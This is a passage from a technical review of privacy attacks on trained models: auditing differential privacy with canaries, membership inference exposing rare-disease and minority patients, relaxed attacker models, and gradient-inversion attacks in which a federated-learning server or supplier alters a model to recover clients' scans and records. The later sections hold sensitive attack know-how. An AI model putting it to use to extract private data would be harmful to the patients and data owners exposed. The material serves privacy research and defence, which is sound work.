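| API access | Final model's answers | Nothing; the target is a random record | 4 (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 |
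| Static poisoning | Final model | One malicious record | Several values | Within about a factor of 10 |
| Intermediate poisoning | Model after every step | One malicious record | 2 (Purchase) | 0.25 |
| Adaptive poisoning | Model after every step | A new malicious record at each step | 2 (Purchase) | 0.37 |
| Gradient attack | Model after every step | A malicious gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dataset attack | Model after every step | A malicious gradient and the whole dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

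Only the two Purchase rows are directly comparable, since the others mix datasets and settings. Across all the experiments, seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker only slightly more than seeing just the final one. Control over the gradients and the dataset mattered more.

In the dataset attack, the attacker labels every record with the untrained network's own prediction, so there is no error to correct and the ordinary gradients vanish. The attacker also sets the learning rate to zero, so the network never changes. Only the added noise then hides the malicious gradient. This setup is extremely artificial and nobody would use it to train a useful model, but the privacy guarantee covers any dataset and any hyperparameters.

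The result mattered most to people trying to improve the proofs. Better accounting had been lowering the proven ε without changing the training, as in Abadi and colleagues' example. The dataset attack showed that a proof allowing the same attacker could lower an ε of 4 only to about 3.6. Lowering it further would require restricting the attacker or changing the algorithm.

### Tighter audits from fewer training runs

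In 2021, the lower bound from an attack matched the proven ε only with a contrived dataset and thousands of trials. Nasr and colleagues obtained lower bounds close to the proven ε in 2023 on ordinary datasets with two training runs, provided that the auditor could see every update.

Their strongest canary is a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one coordinate, where it equals the clipping norm C. At each step, the auditor measures the noisy sum along that coordinate, once with the canary and once without. The two sets of measurements form the same pair of bell curves as in the derivation of the reconstruction ceiling. Each step therefore serves as a small trial of its own. The auditor estimates

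μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN),

again with FP and FN at their highest plausible values. She then converts μ to ε and combines the steps.

This works better than the general formula because the auditor knows the shape of the noise, so she can use common outcomes to infer how often very rare ones occur. In one comparison, it gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas the general formula needed 100 million.

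Suppose one full-batch step is meant to use σ = 1, which gives an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but a mistake in the code halves the noise. The true ε is then about 10. With 1,000 observations of each kind, the general formula would typically give a lower bound of about 3.2 even for the best possible attack. That is below 4.4, so the faulty code would pass. The formula for μ would give about 8.8, so the audit would catch the mistake. Nasr and colleagues did find bugs in real code that earlier audits had missed.

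The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian, so a bug that changed the shape of the noise distribution could make the result unreliable. In most of their experiments, the researchers also put the canary into every batch, so these experiments test the clipping and the noise but not the random sampling of records.

Even two training runs may be too many for a very large model, so Steinke and colleagues use one. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and guesses the results of the flips. She may abstain on canaries whose scores are unclear. If δ = 0, her probability of guessing each flip correctly is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. If she makes 1,000 guesses and gets more than about 770 right, she can reject a claimed ε of 1 with 95% confidence.

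Steinke and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canary gradients. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The bounds are looser than those from two runs, so this audit would miss some bugs that the 2023 method would catch.

Later work has narrowed that gap. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report the first tight one-run results for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, observe that turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess loses information, so they add up the scores instead. The total approaches a bell curve, from which they derive higher lower bounds. Their analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the auditor sees the intermediate steps. For an auditor who sees only the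 final model, the gap between the measured and proven ε is still large, according to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025).

### Audits that use reconstruction

The quantile-regression paper also describes a one-run audit as a reconstruction game. The auditor divides the canaries into sets of K, trains on one randomly chosen canary from each set and guesses which one it was. This is Hayes and colleagues' candidate-list game, played many times in a single training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that Hayes and colleagues' upper bounds on reconstruction success can also be used to audit an implementation. With ten candidates and one full-batch step at σ = 1, for example, a success rate reliably above 38.9% would mean that the code doesn't provide the protection it should.

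In language models, an auditor can test reconstruction without a list of candidates. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages, with canary texts mixed in. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten. Since a model can guess some endings from ordinary language, they subtracted the number it got right for similar canaries it had never seen.

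Random strings of tokens make canaries that are easy to tell apart from everything else, but a model fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, as is common, may fail to learn them. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write emails with its randomness turned up, which produced unusual but readable canaries that gave stronger attacks than earlier designs. Reconstruction worked best with less randomness than membership inference did, so an auditor who tunes canaries for one attack may underestimate the other. Most of these results concern models trained without differential privacy, so the audit measures memorisation rather than testing a claimed ε.

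### The most exposed patient

Salem and colleagues use "worst case" to refer to the most exposed patient, who can be at risk even from an attacker with few powers. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of worst case and is the source of news reports in August 2026 that medical AI exposes minority and rare-disease patients most.

The attack was membership inference, not reconstruction. The attacker already has a patient's record and tries to tell whether a diagnostic model was trained on it by checking how confident the model is in the correct diagnosis. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. To measure the risk for each record, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients. They scored each record by the probability that a model trained on it would be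 more confident than one that wasn't. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means they can always tell. Each patient's score was the highest among their records.

Across seven datasets, the attack's average success was close to guessing, yet in every dataset a few patients had scores near 1. Taking each patient's highest score inflates the figures somewhat. In the mammography dataset, which has about 18 images per patient, sampling error alone could give a patient whose true scores are all 0.5 a highest score of about 0.57, but it can't explain scores above 0.95.

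Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of 16,523 skin photographs, none scored 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large network pretrained on millions of everyday photographs. The larger network was also much better at diagnosis, so the hospital might have good reasons to want it.

Knolle and colleagues then compared the most exposed 1% of records with the whole dataset. In emergency-department records, Black patients appeared in this group 31% more often than expected, patients with cancer 18% more often and patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, 126% more often. In the mammography dataset, images with signs of possible cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation with group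 size was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the pattern. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites evidence that memorisation in medical image generators also depends on how rare and distinctive a sample is. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the same patients are most exposed to reconstruction.

Differential privacy reduced the risk for the exposed patients too. At ε = 1, however, some patients' scores exceeded the limit implied by the guarantee. The guarantee still held, because it applied to single records and some patients had contributed several. For δ = 0, a guarantee of ε per record becomes kε for a patient with k records, because each additional record can multiply the probabilities by another factor of e^ε. With 18 images per patient, an ε of 1 per image becomes a much weaker guarantee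 of 18 per patient. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires counting a patient's whole contribution as one unit. Auditors must also group records by patient. When the researchers first split the data by record, similar images of the same patient fell on both sides of the split, which led them to underestimate the risk.

### Do audits exaggerate the danger?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference is a real threat only if the attacker can be almost certain of the answer and the data meet strict conditions. For instance, if a dataset covers a whole population, membership reveals nothing because everyone is in it.

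The demand for near-certainty is reasonable because audits usually include a canary in the training data half the time, while most people a real attacker might ask about are not in the data. When half the candidates are members, about 89% of those flagged by the attack with a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% are members. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are members, the same attack would flag about two members and 20 non-members, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

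An audit's ε is therefore a poor estimate of how many patients will come to harm. It measures how much leakage the training procedure permits, but not how often anyone will attack, whether they will have the necessary records or what they would do with the result. The ε of 3.6 from the dataset attack describes a training run that could never produce a working model.

A few practical attacks should not replace the audit, because their failure does not prove that a model is safe. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, note that organisations often cite failed attacks to defend a large ε, even though a better attack could overturn the conclusion. Knolle and colleagues' attacker needed only one query to the target model for each record. The attack nearly always worked on some patients, but an average over all patients would have hidden this.

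Swanberg and colleagues separate auditing from estimating risk, although the mathematics overlaps. An auditor checks whether a procedure meets its privacy guarantee, so the audit should use the strongest permitted attack. To estimate the chance that the clinic researcher recovers a scan, the hospital also has to specify what she knows before she opens the model file.

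## What changes when the attacker does not have the target record?

The clinic researcher can't use the attacks described so far because she has never seen the scan that the hospital wants to protect. Standard proofs don't account for this. They assume that the attacker knows the sum of every clipped gradient except the target's. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* describes this assumption as unrealistic but says it simplifies the analysis. In *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023) calculated how much tighter the limits on an attack become if the attacker has no copy of the target record but keeps the other advantages. The relaxed tier of the medical-imaging study comes from this work.

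### The relaxed game

Kaissis and colleagues set out their model as a game of membership inference:

1. The attacker puts together a dataset D, chooses the training function and the noise mechanism, and sends them to a curator.
2. The curator flips a coin and either trains on D alone or adds one record that the attacker has never seen.
3. The curator returns the noisy result, which can be a model or a gradient.
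4. The attacker says whether the curator added a record.

In the worst-case version, the attacker also knows the extra record.

The motivating example is a hospital that shares its model but never its data, so outsiders, such as a clinic researcher, have only similar data from elsewhere. The attacker in the game is much stronger than these outsiders because he chose every record except the target. A limit on his success therefore also applies to the researcher, provided she knows nothing about the target.

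Balle and colleagues' informed attacker doesn't have the target record either, but may have a short list of candidates and can calculate the gradient each would produce. The relaxed attacker has no candidates, which determines the test they can use.

### A test without a direction

Suppose the curator returns a single number. As in the worst-case attack, the attacker subtracts the value D alone would give. If the curator added no record, the remainder is noise centred on zero. Adding a record moves that centre, by at most C in DP-SGD.

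Unlike the worst-case attacker, the relaxed attacker doesn't know whether the record raises or lowers the number, so they can't calculate how likely the remainder would be with the record included. They can conclude that the curator added a record only if the remainder is too extreme to be noise alone.

No single test is best for every possible record. The best test for a record that pushes the number up flags large positive remainders, but it would almost always miss a record that pushes the number down. The attacker therefore has to flag any remainder far from zero in either direction. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens*, had already analysed an attacker who knows the distance between the two possible results but not the direction from one to the other.

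As before, μ is the largest possible shift in standard deviations of the noise, or 1/σ for one step of DP-SGD. At a false-positive rate of α, the relaxed attacker's lowest possible false-negative rate is

j(α) = Φ(c − μ) − Φ(−c − μ), with c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2).

Here c is the cut-off in standard deviations. The attacker halves α because they have to divide their false positives between two tails.

With α = 0.1 and μ = 1, the worst-case attacker needs only one cut-off, at 1.28, and detects the record 38.9% of the time, as before. The relaxed attacker needs two, at 1.645 and −1.645. If the record pushes the number up, the remainder exceeds the upper cut-off 26.0% of the time and falls below the lower one 0.4% of the time, so the power of the test is 26.4%. Guessing a direction and running the one-sided test would give an average power of only 20.0%.

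Not knowing the sign therefore weakens the attacker about as much as halving their false-positive rate would. It lowers ε by about ln 2, or 0.69. In an experiment with 70 noisy answers about the same data, Kaissis and colleagues calculated ε = 3.63 for the worst-case attacker and 2.94 for the relaxed one, both at δ = 0.01.

### Why extra dimensions weaken the attacker

A network has many weights, so the remainder is usually a long list of numbers, which the target could shift in a huge number of directions. The attacker can still measure the remainder's length. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the squared length of d coordinates of noise averages d and varies by about √(2d) from one draw to the next. The target adds at most μ² to that average, which is at most about μ²/√(2d) times the normal variation. This ratio shrinks as d grows.

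At μ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 10%, the power of an attacker without the target record falls from 26.4% in one dimension to about 12% in 50 dimensions, barely better than the 10% expected by chance. Kaissis and colleagues' 2022 paper reports the same effect as a drop in ε from 3.11 in one dimension to 0.46 in 30 dimensions, at δ = 10⁻⁴. The worst-case attacker's power doesn't fall as dimensions are added, because they know the target's direction.

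An attacker who controls the dataset and the model may be able to undo this protection by arranging for any new record to change only one coordinate. They can then ignore the other coordinates and return to the one-dimensional problem, which is why Kaissis and colleagues use d = 1 for most of their guarantees. The server operator might be able to do this, but the clinic researcher couldn't.

But she might have a rough idea of the direction. Suppose she calculates the gradient of a similar liver scan and runs a one-sided test along it. If the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the target's is r, her test detects a shift of rμ. In the example above, r = 0.65 is enough to match the 26.4% limit, and r = 0.1 roughly matches the 12% in 50 dimensions. Kaissis and colleagues describe an attacker who may have related data, but their formula assumes she can't use it to guess the direction.

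### From membership to reconstruction

Kaissis and colleagues derived the reconstruction ceiling 1 − f(κ) with the worst-case attacker in mind, but noted that the argument also applies to weaker attackers if the best test available to them is known. The appendix to the relaxed-model paper therefore substitutes the relaxed trade-off function, which gives

γ = 1 − j(κ).

With a baseline success rate of 10%, the upper bound on reconstruction success after one full-batch step at σ = 1 falls from 38.9% to 26.4%. The table shows the results of both formulas for other baselines, assuming one dimension and a target whose gradient points in the same direction at every step.

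| Baseline κ | Worst-case, 1 step | Relaxed, 1 step | Worst-case, 10 steps | Relaxed, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 67.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.19% | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.055% | 0.032% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

The relaxation makes the most difference when there is already a lot of noise. After ten steps at σ = 1, it makes little difference for a patient whose scan the attacker already had a one-in-ten chance of guessing.

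Kaissis and colleagues calculated both ceilings for three training tasks at a baseline of 10%, and the relaxed ceiling was substantially lower. They consider this baseline highly pessimistic, because a random guess among the more than one million photographs in ImageNet would be right about one time in a million.

The step from membership to reconstruction needs an odd assumption. An attacker can infer from a long remainder that the curator added something, but not what it was, because two very different scans can produce remainders of the same length. Ziller and colleagues therefore assume that their hypothetical tool either returns a perfect copy or fails, so the attacker only has to judge which has happened. They acknowledge that no practical scenario meets their assumptions, and real attacks also return blurred and partly correct images.

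The relaxed ceiling holds only if an attacker who receives a perfect copy of the target record judges it without calculating its gradient. The gradient would give them the missing direction, so they could run the one-sided test, and the worst-case ceiling would apply. The relaxed ceiling is therefore better supported as a limit on detecting an unknown record than as a limit on reconstructing one.

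### Audits and gains in accuracy

Kaissis and colleagues tested their formula on a single-input classifier trained on synthetic data, repeating the attack 1,024 times. An attack that used the model's confidence scores had error rates very close to the predicted ones at μ = 1. When they inserted a gradient of the maximum length and measured the remainder directly, the results matched the prediction exactly.

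Another audit tested the attack on a linear network with a 50-dimensional hidden layer, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, at μ = 2. The attack was much weaker than in one dimension, as the theory predicts. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the formulas give a power of about 19% in 50 dimensions and 64% in one. These audits confirm the mathematics for an attacker who doesn't know the direction, but they can't show whether a real outsider would know it.

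The hospital can also use less noise against a weaker attacker. Kaissis and colleagues trained models with a standard privacy guarantee. They then lowered the noise until the relaxed attacker faced about the same error rates as the worst-case attacker had faced before, and trained again for the same number of steps.

| Task | Nominal ε | Accuracy with worst-case noise | Accuracy with relaxed noise | Ordinary ε for the relaxed noise |
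|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | 67% | 81% | About 6 |
| SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 1 | 78% | 80% | About 2.5 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10 | 46% | 48% | About 19 |

The large gain in accuracy was on CIFAR-10, the only task for which the researchers trained a network from scratch. For the other two, they adapted part of a network already trained on other data, and accuracy rose by only two points. The last column shows the weaker protection that remains if the attacker does know the target. For the CIFAR-10 model, this is ε ≈ 6, although the noise was set for a nominal ε of 1.

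The difference between 1 and 6 is far larger than the 0.69 that one unknown sign would explain. Kaissis and colleagues accounted for sampled batches by combining a separate magnitude test from each of the 1,000 steps, which discards the sign at every step. An attacker who added up the signed remainders before taking the magnitude would lose the sign only once. If the target's contribution pointed in the same direction throughout training, this attacker could exceed the relaxed limit. Much of the 14-point gain therefore depends on how the attacker combines the steps, as well as on the missing record.

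### When the attacker learns more

If the clinic researcher later obtains the target scan, she can run the one-sided test on her copy of the model. Kaissis and colleagues proved that extra information can't reduce the protection below the ordinary differential privacy guarantee for the noise actually used. This helps a hospital that kept the noise high and calculated the relaxed risk only for reference, but it helps much less if the hospital lowered the noise to improve accuracy.

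Kaissis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a relaxed guarantee only alongside the full one, for example in a "privacy certificate" for the model. In their 2022 paper, they also suggest weighting the two guarantees by the probability that the attacker lacks the data. If the hospital is 95% sure that nobody outside has the scan, the combined ceiling in the one-step example is 27.0%. The 95% is hard to justify, especially for a model that people may keep for decades.

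The relaxed guarantee also fails under adaptive composition, in which someone chooses each new computation after seeing earlier results. This is because a first model may reveal which way the target pushes the gradients, and the attacker can then use a one-sided test on the second model. Kaissis and colleagues allow several releases only if the curator fixes the data and settings in advance. They count ordinary DP-SGD as such a case, although each step's gradients depend on the noisy results of earlier steps. The guarantee clearly does not cover a server operator who changes the model during training.

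### Earlier definitions based on partial knowledge

Researchers tried to account for an attacker's ignorance long before the relaxed model. Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019), in *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, give the example of a referendum with 10 million voters. Even an attacker who knows 99% of the votes does not know the other 100,000. If each of these is equally likely to be yes or no, the number of yes votes among them has a standard deviation of about 158, which hides any one person's vote. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, points out that election officials publish exact counts on this basis and that adding noise to them would be unacceptable.

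Noiseless privacy formalises this idea by treating the unknown records as the source of randomness. When records are related, this definition can have the strange result that a less informed attacker counts as more dangerous. Suppose every record is close to +1 or every record is close to −1, and the attacker doesn't know which. Publishing the average then reveals roughly what each record is, so it counts as a serious leak, even though no single record has much effect on the average. An attacker who already knew which case held would learn almost nothing.

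A later definition, distributional differential privacy, avoids this problem but has a worse one. Under this definition, a release is private if someone without the target record could have produced something similar. Desfontaines and colleagues show that if every record appears twice, publishing the whole dataset satisfies it with ε = 0, because anyone could copy the missing record from its duplicate. Medical datasets with several similar images per patient come close to this case.

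Desfontaines and colleagues also separate passive attackers, who know some of the records, from active ones, who can influence them. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease only if it exceeds 20. This threshold can protect patients from a passive attacker. An active attacker could add fake patients with the disease until the count without the target is exactly 20, so that the hospital publishes the number only if the target has the disease.

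Repeated questions are a problem for all these definitions, because each answer reduces the uncertainty that protects the patients. A hospital might publish the exact number of patients with hepatitis, then publish it again after one patient has left. Each number may be harmless alone, but the difference reveals whether that patient had hepatitis. Differential privacy adds fresh noise to every answer.

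*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2026) offers partial protection against an attacker who knows only how the data are distributed. The curator randomly divides the records into separate groups and answers each question from a different group. Any one patient then affects only one answer, and the attacker doesn't know which. In some of the paper's examples, the curator can answer significantly more questions this way than with differential privacy, for the same loss of accuracy. But each answer uses fewer records, so ten questions about 131 liver scans would leave about 13 scans for each.

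There may be little room for a weaker definition that also handles repeated releases well. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, consider any measure of privacy that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't depend on the order of the records or on how people label their values.
- It rules out releases that reveal almost the whole dataset.
- The privacy loss from many releases grows more slowly than their number.
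- More data can improve privacy in proportion.

Any statistical task that can be solved under such a weaker privacy measure can provably also be solved with ordinary differential privacy, given enough extra data. With the best known rate of composition, the number of records needed is roughly the square of the original number. A hospital with 131 scans would need about 17,000, so the weaker guarantee still has practical appeal for a dataset that small.

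### Relaxations that leak the data

Some relaxations change which datasets the guarantee covers rather than what the attacker knows. For example, individual differential privacy covers only pairs of neighbouring datasets that include the actual one, on the grounds that the other datasets don't exist. The curator can then set the noise according to how much one record could change the answer for the actual data, which often means adding much less noise.

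Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, used the amount of noise to recover the data. Suppose an attacker asks whether more than 40 patients are aged between 60 and 65, and the curator encodes yes as 1 and no as 0. If the true count is 70, changing one record can't alter the answer, so the curator adds no noise. If the count is 40 or 41, changing one record could alter it, so the curator adds noise. At ε = 0.01 the noise has a scale of 100, and the attacker might receive 137.2. Since this is neither 0 nor 1, the attacker learns that the count is 40 or 41, whereas an exact "yes" would have revealed only that it was at least 41.

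The attacker can reconstruct the entire dataset by varying the age range and the threshold, however small the claimed ε, as long as the dataset has more than two records. The attack still works if the curator always adds at least some noise. A similar attack on bootstrap differential privacy recovers every distinct record, though not how often each one occurs. Both definitions meet the usual formal requirements for composition and post-processing, so meeting them is not enough to show that a definition protects privacy.

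Kaissis and colleagues' relaxation doesn't have this flaw. It still scales the noise to the largest change that any record could cause in any dataset, so an attacker learns nothing about the data from the amount of noise, and an ordinary differential privacy guarantee still holds. Its weak point is the claim about what the attacker knows.

Swanberg and colleagues keep ordinary differential privacy instead of defining a separate relaxed guarantee, and they describe a weaker attacker by a lower baseline, which they can set separately for each patient. Their method also limits how many patients an attacker can expose at once. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a baseline of 10% for each of 131 patients, an attacker would expect to guess about 13 records correctly without the release and at most about 30 with it. If the attacker later learns more, the hospital can recalculate the limit with a higher baseline,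 and the original guarantee still holds. The method requires the attacker's uncertainty about each patient to be independent of the others, which may not be true of relatives or of repeated scans that the hospital counts as separate records.

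## What can a trusted participant recover by altering the model?

The limits in the previous sections apply only if someone clips the gradients and adds noise before the attacker sees them. If the hospitals in the consortium send unmodified gradients, the server operator, who also chooses the model they train, can alter it so that the updates contain exact copies of some of the scans.

### Passive and active servers

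An honest-but-curious, or passive, server follows the agreed protocol while its operator studies what it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) specifies that such a server does not change the model, the loss function, the training procedure or the clients' software, and says most deployed federated systems assume this. The operator of an active server, which many papers call malicious, changes the architecture, the weights or the batch size so that the updates reveal more about the clients' data.

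The boundary between an honest-but-curious server and one that alters the model is blurred, because someone has to choose the model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) treats the server as honest-but-curious even though it prescribes an architecture with extra trainable parts that make the clients' images easier to recover. Those parts also make the model more accurate, so the clients have a reason to accept them. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) note in *Robbing the Fed* that many earlier attacks by supposedly honest servers worked best on particular architectures, such as very wide networks. They also find it contrived to assume a passive server when the person who wants the data runs it, since that person could change the model.

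"Trusted" means only that the clients follow the server's instructions without checking them, as in the medical study. The attacker may be the server's operator or someone else with access to it. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) mentions rogue employees and outsiders who have taken control of the server.

A member hospital could also be the attacker, so securing the server is not always enough. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data, and reports that some standard defences may increase the leakage.

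### Why a gradient can contain an image

The attacks rely on a simple property of linear layers. Such a layer consists of units, each of which multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. For an image with three pixels, a unit calculates

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the bias b by a small amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is g. Raising w₁ by that amount raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g · x₁. The same holds for the other pixels. The weight gradient is therefore the whole image multiplied by g, and dividing it by the bias gradient returns the image:

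x = (weight gradient) / (bias gradient).

Suppose the pixels are (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and g is −0.4. The hospital sends a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) and a bias gradient of −0.4. The operator divides each entry of the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the pixels. He doesn't need to know the image's label or what such images usually look like. The division fails only if g is zero. If the layer is deeper in the network, the division recovers the layer's input, which is a processed version of the image.

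Now suppose the hospital trains on two images at once. The second has pixels (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), and its g at the same unit is −0.1. The weight gradients add up to (−0.16, −0.21, −0.39) and the bias gradients to −0.5. Averaging over the batch halves all four numbers, so their ratios stay the same. When the operator divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient, he gets (0.32, 0.42, 0.78), a weighted average with four parts of the first image to one part of the second. From this unit alone, he can't separate the two images or even tell that there were two. If the two values of g had opposite signs, one of the weights in the average would be negative.

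A large batch doesn't always mix the images in this way. Many networks apply a ReLU to each unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If an image makes a unit's z negative, small changes to that unit's weights don't affect the loss for that image, so the image's g for that unit is zero. A unit whose z is positive for only one image in the batch therefore reveals that image exactly, however large the batch is.

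An active attacker tries to give as many images as possible their own unit. The easiest way is to set the batch size to one, so that no images are mixed together. Ziller and colleagues did this after placing two linear layers in front of the original network. Without noise, they recovered nearly every image in all three of their datasets, but fewer than 5% in one of them when they kept the real batch size of 3,328.

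A hospital can't rely on large batches to protect its images if the operator controls the model. In *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) note that storing B images of N values each takes at least B × N parameters, and that unless noise is added, an attacker can easily design a model that keeps the images separate. For 64 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 9.6 million parameters, which is not unusual for an image network. They recommend testing defences on single records.

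### The first attacks with altered models

Most earlier attacks searched for the data. The attacker starts with random pixels and adjusts them until their gradient matches the one the client sent. This can work for a single image, but different batches may produce almost the same gradient, so the search often ends with the wrong images. According to Fowl and colleagues, one of the best search methods recovered only 28% of a batch of 48 ImageNet photographs, even by a generous measure. Searching also took Boenisch and colleagues about an hour on a high-end graphics processor for one small CIFAR-10 photograph, whereas division took milliseconds.

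Fowl and colleagues placed an extra 128-unit layer in front of a standard image network. The layer sorted images by a simple property, such as average brightness, so that an attacker could tell many of them apart in the gradient. They recovered most of a set of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly from an update averaged over all 64.

They also built a version that looks for just one image in a very large batch. It recovered a picture of a minibus from an average over 16,384 photographs, in such detail that the researchers blanked out the licence plate before publishing it. The change added only about 1% to the network's parameters. They calculated that an attacker who knows roughly how large the batches will be can expect to recover one record from every four batches, whatever their size.

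Boenisch and colleagues altered only the weights. With ordinary random weights and 1,000 units, a passive server could extract 21.8% of a batch of 100 ImageNet images. The altered weights raised this to 45.7%. For handwritten digits, the share rose from about 6% to 54%. The attacker needed a few similar records to tune the weights, but records from a different dataset with the same dimensions often worked too.

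They also tested the attack on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of each batch that they recovered exactly.

| Reviews in the batch | Passive server | Active server |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 55.2% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 25.4% | 65.4% |
| 200 | 12.8% | 25.5% |

Cutting the batch from 100 reviews to 20 increased the share of the batch recovered more than altering the weights did, but it also reduced the number of reviews in each round. A passive server would recover about 18 reviews from a batch of 20, and an active one about 65 from a batch of 100. The percentage matters more to an operator who wants one particular patient's scan, while the count matters more to one who wants as many scans as possible.

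Clients often take several training steps before they send anything. This made little difference to reconstruction in networks made up of linear layers, where Boenisch and colleagues recovered 58% of a client's 50 CIFAR-10 images after one pass through the data and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, which process images in small patches, the reconstructions got worse with each pass.

### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

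The 2021 attacks worked less well on tables, such as laboratory results, than on images. Each unit draws a flat boundary through the space of possible records and responds only to those on one side, so it can isolate a patient at the edge of the batch, such as the oldest, but not one whose values lie in the middle of everyone else's. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Cutting Through Privacy* that for random data with a fixed number of fields, the share of records that such attacks can isolate approaches zero as the batch grows.

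One attack got around this limit by sending the same client a series of altered models and comparing the client's responses. It recovered batches of up to 4,096 records perfectly, and the attacker needed to know only the approximate range of the data. The attack requires a client that takes part in many rounds, which is more likely in a consortium of hospitals than among millions of phones.

An attacker also has to know which reconstructions are genuine. A person can often recognise a badly reconstructed photograph, but a false row of numbers may look as plausible as a real one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a client with 2,048 census records about income. After four rounds, the 2025 attack had recovered nearly 1,000 genuine records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker had no way to tell them apart. The new attack checks mathematically that a record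 has been isolated. It recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the client trained a small network of linear layers and used all its data at every step.

Convolutional networks are harder to attack because the first linear layer usually comes late and receives processed images. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still reconstructed the original images without changing the architecture. One of its datasets was HAM10000, a collection of skin photographs that the medical study also used. For batches of 256, the average fidelity score corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 1% of the brightness range. Some reconstructions may have failed completely despite this average, but most would be easy to recognise. For batches of 32, the reconstructions were practically exact.

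A passive server can now also separate some images that share a unit. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) first recovers the images that have a unit to themselves, then subtracts their contributions from the rest of the gradient, which leaves other images alone in their units. In the example above, an operator who had found the first image through another unit could subtract its contribution from the shared unit. That would leave (−0.08, −0.01, −0.03) and −0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives the second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3).

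With this method, a server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Five years earlier, Boenisch and colleagues' active attack had recovered about half of a batch of 100. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also altered the model, they recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many datasets. Both versions of their method need only one round and recover each record's label.

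The method requires a network that begins with a linear layer followed by a ReLU. Networks for tabular data often do, but image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A consortium that trains on laboratory results may therefore be exposed even if the operator doesn't alter the model. If the consortium trains a standard convolutional network on liver scans, this attack doesn't apply directly, and the operator has more to gain from altering the model.

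### Tampered starting weights

A supplier can alter the model without running the server. A hospital may start from a pretrained network, which the supplier could tamper with beforehand. Ziller and colleagues cite research in which such attacks also worked with corrupted pretrained models. The supplier would still have to see some result of the hospital's training, such as a published model. Training adds multiples of the gradients to the starting weights, so the finished weights can retain a record of those gradients if later steps don't overwrite it.

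### Which defences remove which powers

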